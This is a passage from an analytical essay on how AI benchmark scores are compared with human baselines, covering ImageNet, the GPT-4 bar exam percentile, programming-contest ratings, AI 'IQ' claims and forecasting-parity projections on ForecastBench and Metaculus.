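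SuperGLUE started with a strong baseline, a system built on BERT, the Google language model that had already pushed up scores on GLUE. This system scored 71.5, against 89.8 for people. Within six months Google's next model, T5, scored 88.9, which is −5 on the chart. Models didn't pass the human score until January 2021, about 20 months after the benchmark came out, compared with about 14 months for GLUE. Contextual AI's remark that SuperGLUE fell even faster than GLUE is therefore fair if it refers to approaching the human score, but not if it refers to passing it.

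A selection effect also makes the newer lines look steeper. In data that end in 2023, a benchmark from 2021 can only count as beaten if models beat it within about two years, while one from 1998 had 25 years. Benchmarks from 2021 on which progress was slow would still be below human performance, or nobody would have thought them worth plotting. However, researchers trained the older systems on examples from the benchmark itself and often tested the newer language models with only a few examples or none, which Contextual AI thought made the newer lines slightly less steep.

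A rough way to check for acceleration without either reference point is to measure how quickly the odds of a right answer grew. On MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits, the best systems misread about 0.7% of the digits in 1998 and 0.23% in 2012. ImageNet tests whether a system can name what is in a photograph, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Benchmark | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Time taken | Growth in the odds of a right answer |
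|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% (1998) | 99.77% (2012) | 14 years | 3-fold |
| ImageNet, five guesses | 71.8% (2010) | 95.06% (early 2015) | over 4 years | 8-fold |
| GPQA Diamond | 38.8% (2023) | 87.7% (late 2024) | about 1 year | 11-fold |

These three cases are hand-picked, and an eightfold gain in odds on photographs may not be equivalent to one on physics problems. MNIST also had so few errors left that smudged or mislabelled digits may have limited the systems' scores. Still, the differences in speed are large and do not come from rescaling. The acceleration is probably real, but its size can't be determined from the slopes.

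### One person's mistakes on ImageNet

The date when AI crosses the human line is the most robust thing on the chart, but it depends entirely on where that line is. In the ImageNet contest, a system got five guesses at which of 1,000 categories described a photo, and it made an error only if all five were wrong. The standard human error rate was 5.1%, from Russakovsky and colleagues' (2014) description of the contest's first five years. As AI Impacts explains in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, this was the result of the better of two expert annotators who had learned many of the categories. Few people practise sorting photos into 1,000 categories, so nobody knows how well a very talented and practised person could do.

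The better annotator was Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, who labelled 1,500 images and got 5.1% wrong. He put the labelling page online, noting that reaching 5.1% took "a lot of training" and inviting visitors to beat GoogLeNet, the Google network with a 6.7% error rate. The other annotator practised less and got about 12% wrong. Russakovsky and colleagues also gave an optimistic estimate of 2.4% for human error.

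| Human error rate | Whose it is | First system below it | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | the less practised annotator | contest winner, 11.7% | 2013 |
| 5.1% | the better annotator | Microsoft network, 4.94% | February 2015 |
| 2.4% | optimistic estimate | contest winner, 2.3% | 2017 |

If the 2010 contest winner is the starting system, GoogLeNet would be at +33, −7 or −17 on the chart, depending on which row's human result is set to zero.

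The Microsoft team announced its 4.94% as the first result to surpass human-level performance, and 2015 became the commonly cited date for that milestone. The margin over Karpathy was 0.16 percentage points, or between two and three mistakes in 1,500 images. The standard error for a sample of that size is about 0.6 points, so a different batch of photos could easily have put him ahead. This matters less because contest entries had error rates well under 4% by the end of the year. The larger uncertainty is how low an error rate a careful person could achieve.

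*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, published in 2020, measured human accuracy much more thoroughly. The researchers wrote a 400-page guide to the categories, relabelled 40,000 images and consulted a dog-show judge with 20 years' experience on the hardest of the 118 breeds. About a fifth of the images had more than one valid label, so the usual one-guess score had counted some correct answers as wrong. When any valid label counted, the most accurate human labeller was about level with the best model of 2020. The scoring is different, so this result can't be added directly to the table as a fourth row. But if the human baseline is the best trained people rather than one student, the crossing moves from 2015 to around 2020.

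### The AI Index version

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has a similar chart with a simpler formula. It shows the best model of each year as a percentage of the human baseline, $100 \times x/h$, for 11 benchmarks. The formula has no starting system, so choosing a stronger one can't change the slopes. The implicit starting point is a raw score of zero, which is worse than guessing on a multiple-choice test. On GPQA Diamond, where the expert baseline is 81.2%, picking one of the four answers at random gets 31% of human performance.

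Stanford HAI explains that a score of 105% means a model performs 5% better than the human baseline. The arithmetic is correct, but the same score can mean very different reductions in mistakes. On ImageNet, where the traditional human baseline is 94.9% accuracy, a model at 105% is right 99.6% of the time and makes about one fourteenth as many mistakes as the human. On GPQA Diamond, a model at 105% makes about a fifth fewer mistakes than the human.

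Percentages of a human baseline are also easy to mistake for percentages of the test. The chapter reports that performance on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing reported faults in real software, rose from about 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025. Stanford HAI specifies in the report's top takeaways that these figures are relative to the human baseline. The Decoder, in *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026), reported a jump "from 60 to nearly 100 percent", which most readers will take to mean that models fixed nearly everything. In the chapter's table of raw scores from February 2026, the leading model solved 76.8% of the problems.

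These numbers are hard to reconcile. If the human baseline were 80%, a score of 76.8% would be 96% of it, which is close to 100%. But the 60% for 2024 would then correspond to a raw score of 48%, while the previous year's edition gave the best 2024 result as 71.7%, or 90% of the same baseline. The two editions most likely drew on different set-ups, since the software around a model affects its score on this test. Progress in 2025 was very large if measured from the lower 2024 figure, but small if measured from the higher one.

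The human baseline has also changed on MMMU, a set of college-level questions that combine text with images. The 2025 edition used a human benchmark of 82.6%, while the 2026 edition uses 88.6%, the score of the best human expert. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, scored 83.2%, which is above the old baseline but more than five points below the new one. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 88.2%. The 2026 edition's top takeaways list multimodal reasoning, which MMMU tests, among the skills in which models now "meet or exceed human baselines". That claim holds for the 2025 baseline, but Gemini's score is 0.4 points below the 2026 one.

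## GPT-4 and the bar exam: percentiles depend on who else sat the test

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, one of the most widely repeated facts about it was its score on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, around the 90th percentile of test-takers, and that its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 213, around the 10th. A percentile is the percentage of a reference population that scores lower. AI seemed to have gone from the bottom tenth of would-be lawyers to the top tenth in one generation.

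Half of the exam's points come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from essays. GPT-4 got 158 out of 200 for the multiple-choice half and 140 out of 200 for the essays. Its total of 298 was 28 points above the most common pass mark, 270, so only a large marking error would change the fact that it passed. Its percentile is much less certain because it depends on who else sat the test.

### Who the other test-takers were

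The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, doesn't publish percentiles. OpenAI listed sources for its percentiles on other exams but none for this one. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the source of the figure. The best clue was a footnote in which Daniel Martin Katz and colleagues, who had run the simulated exam, wrote that GPT-4 would approach the 90th percentile on a chart "from a recent exam administration".

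The best-known charts of this kind come from Illinois, which published them until 2019 for its own, similar exam. A score of 300 is at the 90th percentile on the February 2019 chart but at the 70th on the July 2018 chart.

The charts differ because most people who sit the exam in February failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. Repeaters do worse. In February 2023, 35% of them passed, compared with 62% of first-timers. The median score on the Illinois charts is about 264 in February and 282 in July. GPT-4's questions came from a July exam, according to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*.

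July has repeaters too, about 23% of candidates nationally. To compare GPT-4 with first-timers only, Martínez had to estimate their scores, assuming a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. First-timers average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. The examiners scale the essays to match, so the average total is about 287.6. For the spread, he used the pass mark and pass rate in New York. If $x$ is the pass mark, $\mu$ the average and $z$ the number of standard deviations from the average that corresponds to the share of people who fail, the standard deviation is

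$$\sigma = \frac{x - \mu}{z}.$$

His published percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is then 0.3 standard deviations above the average, which puts it ahead of 62% of first-timers.

Martínez also compared GPT-4 with people who passed, since they are the ones who become lawyers. About 31% of first-timers score below 270. Of every 100 first-timers, then, 62 score below GPT-4, but 31 of those fail. That leaves 31 out of 69 successful candidates below GPT-4, or 45%. (Martínez's abstract has 48%, but his results have 45%, and the arithmetic supports the lower figure.)

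| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. Its essays compare decently with those of February candidates but poorly with those of people who went on to practise law. Martínez thinks the essays are closer to a lawyer's work than the multiple-choice questions are.

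The 15th percentile is the roughest estimate in the table. To get it, Martínez dropped everyone with an essay score below 135, half the pass mark. But some people pass with weaker essays because they do well on the multiple-choice questions, so GPT-4's true percentile among successful candidates is probably somewhat higher.

On the other hand, the essay score may be too generous. Official graders use a detailed marking guide, train for the job and practise on a shared set of 30 essays until their marks agree. Katz and colleagues were lawyers without that training, and they compared GPT-4's essays with sample "good" answers from Maryland whose scores are unknown. At first they knew which essays were GPT-4's, although independent lawyers who later marked blinded samples gave equal or higher scores. The size of the error is unclear, and even its direction is uncertain.

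### Equal gains in score, unequal gains in percentile

Even if everyone agreed that first-timers were the right comparison, the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would still look different in percentiles than in points, because test scores bunch in the middle. A small improvement there moves a score past many test takers, but near the top or bottom it moves past very few.

For a normal distribution, the percentile of a score $x$ is

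$$p = 100 \times \Phi\!\left(\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the fraction of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. Take a test with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Going from 50 to 60 takes a person from the 50th percentile to the 84th. Going from 70 to 80 takes them from 97.7 to 99.9. Both gains are 10 points, but the first is worth 34 percentile points and the second about 2.

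GPT-4 scored 85 points higher than GPT-3.5 on the bar exam. We can use Martínez's estimates for first-time test takers to compare this gain with an 85-point step below GPT-3.5's score and another above GPT-4's.

| Score | Percentile among first-timers | Gain in points | Gain in percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | below 0.001 | | |
| 213 (GPT-3.5) | 1.7 | 85 | 1.7 |
| 298 (GPT-4) | 61.7 | 85 | 60 |
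| 383 | 99.7 | 85 | 38 |

A model that went from 128 to 213 would have improved by as many points as GPT-4 did, and almost nobody would have noticed. GPT-4's step happened to cross the most crowded part of the distribution. The February chart makes the jump look larger still, because its median of 264 lies between the two models' scores and its candidates are bunched around it. Against February takers, GPT-3.5 was at about the 2nd percentile and GPT-4 near the 90th. (OpenAI's 10th percentile for GPT-3.5 seems to be a loose reading of "below the 10th" in the footnote by Katz and colleagues.)

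The improvement is still large. Eighty-five points is about 2.4 standard deviations, and Martínez calls the gain impressive on his own figures. But the 80-point gain in percentile depends partly on where the two scores fell in the distribution. The scaled score may also have unequal steps, so two 85-point gains would be equal only in the exam's own units.

OpenAI's results on another exam also show percentile gains shrinking near the top, without any assumption that scores follow a bell curve. On the verbal part of the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school, GPT-3.5 scored 154 (63rd percentile), a version of GPT-4 that couldn't see images scored 165 (96th), and the full GPT-4 scored 169 (99th). Each extra point added an average of three percentile points between the first two models, but less than one between the two versions of GPT-4.

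Small differences in testing also cause large changes in percentile near the middle of the score distribution. GPT-4 got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right when Martínez simply asked it to answer them, and 79.5% when he gave it worked examples and tailored instructions. The difference was 14 points on the 200-point scale, enough to raise GPT-4 from the 64th percentile of first-timers to the 87th. If the essay graders had been nine points too generous, its essays would fall from the 42nd percentile to the 24th.

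The school testers' standard scores avoid the stretching, because they count standard deviations instead of people overtaken.

### The case for percentiles

People ask for percentiles because they want to know how a model compares with particular people. A score of 298 is little help to a law firm deciding whether to give a model some of its drafting. Like the translation agency, the firm needs to compare the model with the people who would otherwise do the work, in this case its associates.

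Choosing a better comparison group can often fix a misleading percentile. In a talk to lawyers quoted in Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez said that first-time takers are the fairest general comparison, and that people who passed are the right one for anybody asking about actual lawyers. For the firm, the relevant figures are therefore in the last row of the table, mainly in the essay column. The February figure is still useful to examiners who worry about candidates secretly using GPT-4 in a February sitting, because they would want to know how it compares with February candidates.

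Candidates gain nothing professionally from beating the pass mark by a wide margin, so differences among those who passed partly reflect how cautiously they prepared. An exam result may also mean something different for a model. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) argues that passing the bar is good evidence that a human can do the job, whereas for AI the exam "measures only performance on the test itself".

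A model that answers legal questions correctly is useful to people who have legal questions. But exams work for humans because people who have the tested skills tend to have other skills that the exam doesn't test, and we can't assume this of a model. GPT-4's essays were below average, even though it beat 79% of first-time test takers at multiple choice. A person with that multiple-choice score would usually write better-than-average essays.

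### Ranks in programming contests

Newer claims of this kind often come from competitive programming, in which people race to write programs that solve puzzles. The website Codeforces gives contestants ratings that work much like chess ratings. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives both a rating and a percentile for each model, so readers can compare the two.

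| System | Rating | Percentile | Gain in rating | Gain in percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th | | |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd | 450 | 51 |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th | 415 | 27 |
| o1-ioi, a version tuned for contests | 2214 | 98th | 541 | 9 |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th | 510 | 1.8 |

The last step is larger than the first in ratings, although the percentiles make progress look as if it had nearly stopped by the end. The rating gap in that last step implies that o3 would finish ahead of o1-ioi about 19 times for every time it finished behind. In February 2026 Google announced a rating of 3455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think, as relayed in the forum post *A major update to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reasoning mode* (2026). If the two companies' ratings are comparable, that is 731 points above o3, but the gain can have raised the percentile by at most 0.2.

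It helps to track the share of people still ahead of the AI instead of the share behind it. That share fell from 89% to 38%, 11%, 2% and 0.2%, which at least shows that the last step was a big one. Once nobody is ahead, though, the share can't show how large the AI's lead is. At the AtCoder World Tour Finals in 2026, an OpenAI system came first in the algorithm contest with 8,300 points, but 4,301 would have been enough, since the next competitor had 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*.

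Percentiles from different contests can't be compared, because the people in them differ. o1-ioi beat 98% of active Codeforces participants but ranked at the 49th percentile in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where countries send their best school pupils. Codeforces participants are also a selective group. Most programmers never enter its contests, so a model at the 62nd percentile there would probably rank much higher among all programmers.

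Scores also depend on the contest rules. At the olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points with the 50 submissions per problem that human contestants get. With 10,000, it scored 362, just over the threshold for a gold medal. In the Codeforces tests, o3 picked its ten submissions per problem from over a thousand candidate programs. It could try each submission against the full set of tests, whereas people see only the preliminary test results during a contest. But OpenAI put o3 at a disadvantage by assigning it the typical human solving time instead of its own faster one.

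Contest ratings are also noisy. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a model that performed at a level above 2600 in one Codeforces round and below 1000 in another, where it solved no problems in eight attempts at each. That gap is wider than the one between GPT-4o and o1-ioi. An average over many rounds, such as the 51 in that paper, is much steadier, but the result of a single contest may mostly reflect which problems came up.

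*LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) argues for ratings over plain success rates because they give an intuitive sense of where a model would rank among people. It estimates a model's rating from the difficulty of the problems the model solves. A problem has difficulty 2000 if a contestant rated 2000 has an even chance of solving it, so the method is close to the Rasch model used in school testing. The rating still depends on the human contestants whose results set the difficulties, but unlike a percentile, it doesn't level off when few people are left to overtake.

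### IQ scores for AI

An IQ is a standard score that ranks a person against a sample of people who took the same test, so it has no meaning without that sample. The average is 100 and each standard deviation is 15 points, so a score of 136 is 2.4 standard deviations above average and higher than about 99.2% of people.

In May 2026 the website AI IQ put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 136. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* describes the method used by the site's creator, the entrepreneur Ryan Shea. He converts scores on 12 AI benchmarks into IQs with "hand-calibrated difficulty curves" and averages them over four kinds of reasoning. No representative sample of people sat the 12 benchmarks. Nearly everybody would score zero on the hardest, such as FrontierMath, so a sample would do little to distinguish an IQ of 110 from one of 130. The 136 is therefore Shea's judgement of how hard the benchmarks are,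 expressed as an IQ.

Some of the site's users told VentureBeat's readers, in effect, that they didn't mind. One found it far easier to follow than "another giant leaderboard table". A buyer can use it to see which model is stronger, but any other index would also show that. The bell curve adds a claim about people that nobody has collected the data to support. On the same scale, GPT-4 Turbo had an IQ of about 75 in October 2023, which would place it below 95% of humans. That seems wrong for its knowledge of physics or its ability to write code.

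TrackingAI, another website, gives models actual IQ-style puzzles. In July 2026 several versions of GPT-5.6 scored 136 on its private question set, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 concluded in *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026) that the model was smarter than 99% of people. An IQ of 136 is above about 99% of people on a bell curve, but TrackingAI wrote or compiled the private questions itself to keep them out of training data, and norms from a published test don't carry over to new questions unless the same people have taken both. The puzzles also mainly test abstract pattern recognition, so even a valid 136 would rank the model only in that skill, not in general intelligence.

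A 2026 forum post, *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)*, makes a bolder calculation. It takes the number of Americans who reach each level of the mathematics competitions and uses the bell curve to convert that rarity into an IQ. About 4.1 million people are born in the US each year and six make the team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, or 1 in 680,000, which corresponds to an IQ of 170. Only about one American every two years gets a perfect score. When AI systems got perfect scores in 2026, the post gave them a "Math IQ" of at least 177.

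This method at least uses real counts of people, but it treats everyone who didn't make the team as less able than those who did. Most of the 4.1 million never train for the olympiad, and the team would have six members even if sixty pupils were equally good. In a country with 41,000 births a year, which also sends a team of six, the same method gives team members an IQ of only 154, even though both teams face the same problems. A score of 42 out of 42 on those problems is impressive on its own, and converting it to an IQ adds uncertainty without telling the reader anything more.

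### Human baselines behind other benchmarks

The bar exam claim could at least be checked, because examiners publish a good deal about who sits the exam and how they do. Benchmark developers usually publish far less. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang et al., 2026) examined 101 reports that introduced benchmarks for answering questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one mentioned a time limit for the participants, and only one gave the screen resolution.

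A percentile based on a small group is imprecise. If a model outscores 18 of 20 people, it is at the 90th percentile of that group, but the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar people it would beat runs from about 68% to 99%.

To find out how much the conditions matter, Kang and colleagues gave 120 people 960 questions from ten of these benchmarks, each reduced to two possible answers. The image appeared either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as the person liked, and the question came either before or after it. Each participant did all four combinations. People were right 66.9% of the time when they saw the image briefly and then read the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and had unlimited time with the image. On one benchmark the gap was 24 points.

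Of the 20 AI models tested, 13 beat the people who had only an 80-millisecond glimpse, and six beat the people who had the question and as much time as they wanted. Nobody would run a serious baseline with such a short glimpse, so the 13 is an extreme case. The comparison with published baselines is more worrying. On V*, a test of finding small details in large images, the published human accuracy is 98.95%, but people in this study reached only 60.6% even under the best conditions, not far above guessing. Kang and colleagues think some details were simply too small to see on a fixed-size screen. Both numbers may be accurate for the people who produced them, but a model scoring 80% would be well below humans by the published baseline and well above them by this study's.

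They recommend giving people and models the same questions, answer options and scoring, showing people the question first, and letting them zoom in where details matter. Changing only the number of answer options shifted human accuracy by 16 to 21 points. They also want reports to state the viewing conditions, the number of participants per question and how much the participants agreed.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI on dangerous chemistry and biology, has similar requirements. Developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and any differences between the human test and the AI's. Developers with no human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

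Stated in full, OpenAI's claim would have been that GPT-4 scored 298 on a bar exam, with essays marked by lawyers who had no official marking guide. That was higher than the scores of nearly 90% of the people who sat a similar exam in Illinois in February 2019, most of whom had probably failed it before.

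## AI forecasters and superforecasters: predicting the date of parity

A parity date is the date when AI is forecast to match a chosen human baseline. Researchers estimate it by extending the trend in the models' scores until it reaches the human score, so an error in the baseline shifts the date by months or years. The best-documented example is forecasting itself, the skill of assigning accurate probabilities to future events. The election forecaster Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a public contest between models and people, drew a trend line and got an estimate close to Cowen's.

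### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast and what happened:

$$B = (f - o)^2,$$

where $f$ is the probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives rain an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if it rains, and (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64, if it stays dry. Lower is better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. Honesty pays under this rule. A forecaster who really believes in the 80% can expect 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 by saying so, but 0.20 by rounding up to 100% or hedging at 60%.

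That 0.16 is also the best average anyone can expect when the true chance is 80%. If the true chance is 95%, an ideal forecaster averages about 0.05, and a careless one who says 80% every time still averages 0.07. So a careless forecaster with easy questions can get a better average than an ideal forecaster with hard ones. *An IRT forecasting model* criticizes average Brier scores for the same reason and proposes estimating people's expertise and the difficulty of events together, as school testers do with pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions.

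### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

The institute's contest, ForecastBench, puts 500 new yes-or-no questions to AI models every two weeks. Half are "market questions" from prediction platforms, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The other half are "dataset questions", which software generates from public data, such as whether a measure of expected inflation will rise over the next year. Nobody knows the answers yet, so no model can have memorised them. A forecaster's overall score is the average of its scores on the two halves.

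The human baseline comes from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Thirty-nine of them made their forecasts in July 2024, and *ForecastBench* (2024) reported that the models available then did worse. Since then, only the models have been given new questions, every two weeks, so the newest models and the superforecasters have no questions in common.

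To compare them anyway, the institute adjusts each score for the difficulty of the question, which on a market question is the Brier score of the market price. Suppose the market gave an event a 70% chance and it happened. The difficulty is 0.09, and a forecaster who said 80% scored 0.04, which is 0.05 better than the market. On an easier question, the market gave a 95% chance to an event that also happened, and another forecaster said 90% and scored 0.01. The second forecaster has the better raw score but did slightly worse than the market, so the adjustment reverses their order.

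Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute uses a statistical model that treats each score as the sum of a term for the forecaster and a term for the question. AI models that took part in several rounds make it possible to compare forecasters who answered different questions. If superforecasters beat an old AI model by 0.04 on shared questions, and a new AI model later beats the old one by 0.03 on other questions, the superforecasters are estimated to be 0.01 ahead of the new model. Chess ratings compare players who have never met in much the same way, and in both cases errors accumulate with each added comparison.

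The adjusted scores are differences, so the institute adds back the average difficulty of the question pool to make them look like ordinary Brier scores. The published score therefore depends on the pool. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the public data, found that the superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026 on the institute's new scale, where 100 is perfect, although their forecasts were two years old and had not changed. The questions in the pool had become harder for the market, and the average difficulty that the institute added back rose by 37%.

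### A straight line to November 2026

*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gave the institute's projected parity date in October 2025. GPT-4, from March 2023, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.131. GPT-4.5, from February 2025, had the best score of any model, 0.101, and the superforecasters had 0.081. A straight line fitted to the scores of each period's leading models fell by about 0.016 a year and reached the superforecasters' score in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

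Dividing the gap of 0.020 by 0.016 a year gives 15 months, which would put parity in May 2026 if counted from GPT-4.5's release. The fitted line gives a later date because GPT-4.5 was ahead of the trend. Oddly, the same post projected parity on market questions in March 2026 and on dataset questions in June, both before the overall date. This is probably because different models led on the two halves, and the overall leader has to be good at both.

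Several models had already clearly overtaken the median forecast of ordinary participants, which fell from second place to 22nd in a year. The size of the drop depends partly on how many models entered.

The institute updated its forecast twice in the following months, first in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) and then in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds).

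| Published | Scale | Parity date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Brier score | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 |
| January 2026 | Brier score | November 2026 | January 2026 to November 2027 |
| March 2026 | Brier score | March 2027 | February 2026 to January 2028 |
| March 2026 | Brier Index | May 2027 | April 2026 to May 2028 |

The last two rows use the same data. The Brier Index is $100 \times (1 - \sqrt{B})$, which puts always answering 50% at 50 and perfect foresight at 100. It ranks forecasters exactly as the Brier score does, but it stretches the good end of the scale. Going from 0.12 to 0.11 adds 1.5 points to the index, and going from 0.05 to 0.04 adds 2.4. A straight line on one scale is therefore a curve on the other, which is why the two dates differ. Kučinskas and colleagues wrote that they had no strong evidence that progress was more linear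 on either. They added that the intervals reflect uncertainty in fitting the line, not uncertainty about whether progress will stay linear. (They also wrote that the index rewards honesty as the Brier score does. After a reader objected, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected this. On a single question, a forecaster maximises the expected index by claiming certainty.)

Two months is a small shift. An error in the human score can move the date of parity further, because the models improve slowly. If the true human score is better than the reported one by $\Delta h$ and the models improve by $r$ a year, parity comes $\Delta h / r$ years later than predicted.

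| Models' improvement per year | Delay if the human score is better by 0.005 | Delay if it is better by 0.010 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.036 | 1.7 months | 3.3 months |
| 0.016 | 3.8 months | 7.5 months |
| 0.008 | 15 months × ½, or 7.5 months | 15 months |

The top row shows the institute's trend for market questions when models don't see the market price. The middle row shows its overall trend, and the bottom row is hypothetical.

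Errors of this size are quite possible. Dominus calculates that the superforecasters beat the market by 0.017 on the 57 of their market questions that had resolved by August 2026, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.035. Market questions make up half the overall score, so this interval alone makes that score uncertain by about 0.008 either way, which could move the parity date six months earlier or later.

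### How the forecast fared

In July 2026, four months before the original forecast date, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system was from Cassi AI, a forecasting company, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. AI had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, a month earlier than forecast, and Cassi's system had just become the first named one to rank above them on market questions.

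On this evidence, the extrapolation did well. July 2026 is inside all four intervals, and Cowen was right. The March updates had the most data but were the furthest off.

But "indistinguishable" is a weaker standard than the one in the forecast, which required the models' line to reach the human score. Superforecasters still topped the table the institute posted that day, which *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces. The p-value for their lead over Cassi was 0.41, meaning that a lead at least this large would appear 41% of the time if the two were equally accurate. For their lead over Google DeepMind, it was 0.14. An imprecise comparison reaches "indistinguishable" sooner than a precise one because it makes a real difference harder to detect. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

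The winners also differed from the models behind the October trend, which had simple prompts and no access to news. Cassi's system searches the web, combines several models and, on market questions, reconsiders any forecast that differs greatly from the market price. In January, Bastani and colleagues reported that this last step improved an earlier version by nearly 0.01, more than half of the remaining gap to superforecasters. The trend may have given roughly the right date partly because people built better software around the models.

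Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the baseline is a snapshot from July 2024 of people who worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better. If teamwork had improved the superforecasters' score by a tenth, from 0.081 to 0.073, the October parity date would have moved to about May 2027. The company has an interest in the answer, but its criticism is fair because "as good as superforecasters" suggests superforecasters working as they normally do.

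It also objects that AI systems may just copy market prices. GPT-4.5 nearly did, with a correlation of 0.994 between its forecasts and the prices in its prompts. But the superforecasters saw the prices too, and some cited them in their reasoning. Dominus suggests asking which forecasters do better than the price. Submitting the market price unchanged would have scored 70.9 on the market questions in August, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. Only Cassi and the superforecasters had a convincing lead over it, and neither lead would remain significant after correcting for the number of entries tested.

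With that many entries, luck also matters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster who expected some model to pass the human mark by chance eventually. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind entries were above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard of dataset questions in March 2026, but that three had fallen below them by April as more questions resolved. By July, 17 entries were above the superforecasters on that leaderboard, which is harder to attribute to luck. The institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would allow a comparison on the same questions.

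### Bots against professionals at Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus compares people and AI on the same questions. It pits a team of the best AI bots against ten of its Pro Forecasters, people it selects for their records on the site. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts.

The site has two main scores, both of which use the logarithm of the probability $p$ that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. As Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains, the baseline score compares a forecast with a fixed guess that gives every outcome the same probability. The peer score compares it with everyone else's forecasts on the question. For a yes-or-no question at a single moment,

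$$\text{baseline} = 100 \times \frac{\ln p - \ln 0.5}{\ln 2}, \qquad \text{peer} = 100 \times (\ln p - \text{average } \ln p \text{ of the others}).$$

Suppose a bot gives 80% to an event that happens. Its baseline score is 68, regardless of what other forecasters predicted. If two other forecasters said 60% and 90%, the bot's peer score is +8.5. If they had said 90% and 95%, its peer score would be −14.5.

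Neither the peer score nor the baseline score is enough on its own to measure a bot's progress from one season to the next. The peer score largely cancels out question difficulty, because everyone faces the same questions, but it falls if a bot's rivals improve while the bot forecasts as well as before. The baseline score is absolute, but it is higher when the questions are easier.

To compare bots with Pros, Metaculus uses a peer score with only two participants, the bot team and the Pro team. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the Pros did, for example 65% where the Pros gave 80%.

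| Season | Bots' score against Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −7 to 6, from the reported p-value |

OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, came into use during the months covered by the first four rows, and bots built on them ranked near the top among bots. Yet anyone who used those rows to measure AI progress would have concluded that it had stopped or reversed.

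Noise could explain the whole decline. The score fell by 8.7 points between the first and fourth seasons, but the intervals imply a standard error of about 7 for that change. Metaculus noted in its report on the fourth season that the true score might have been −15 all along.

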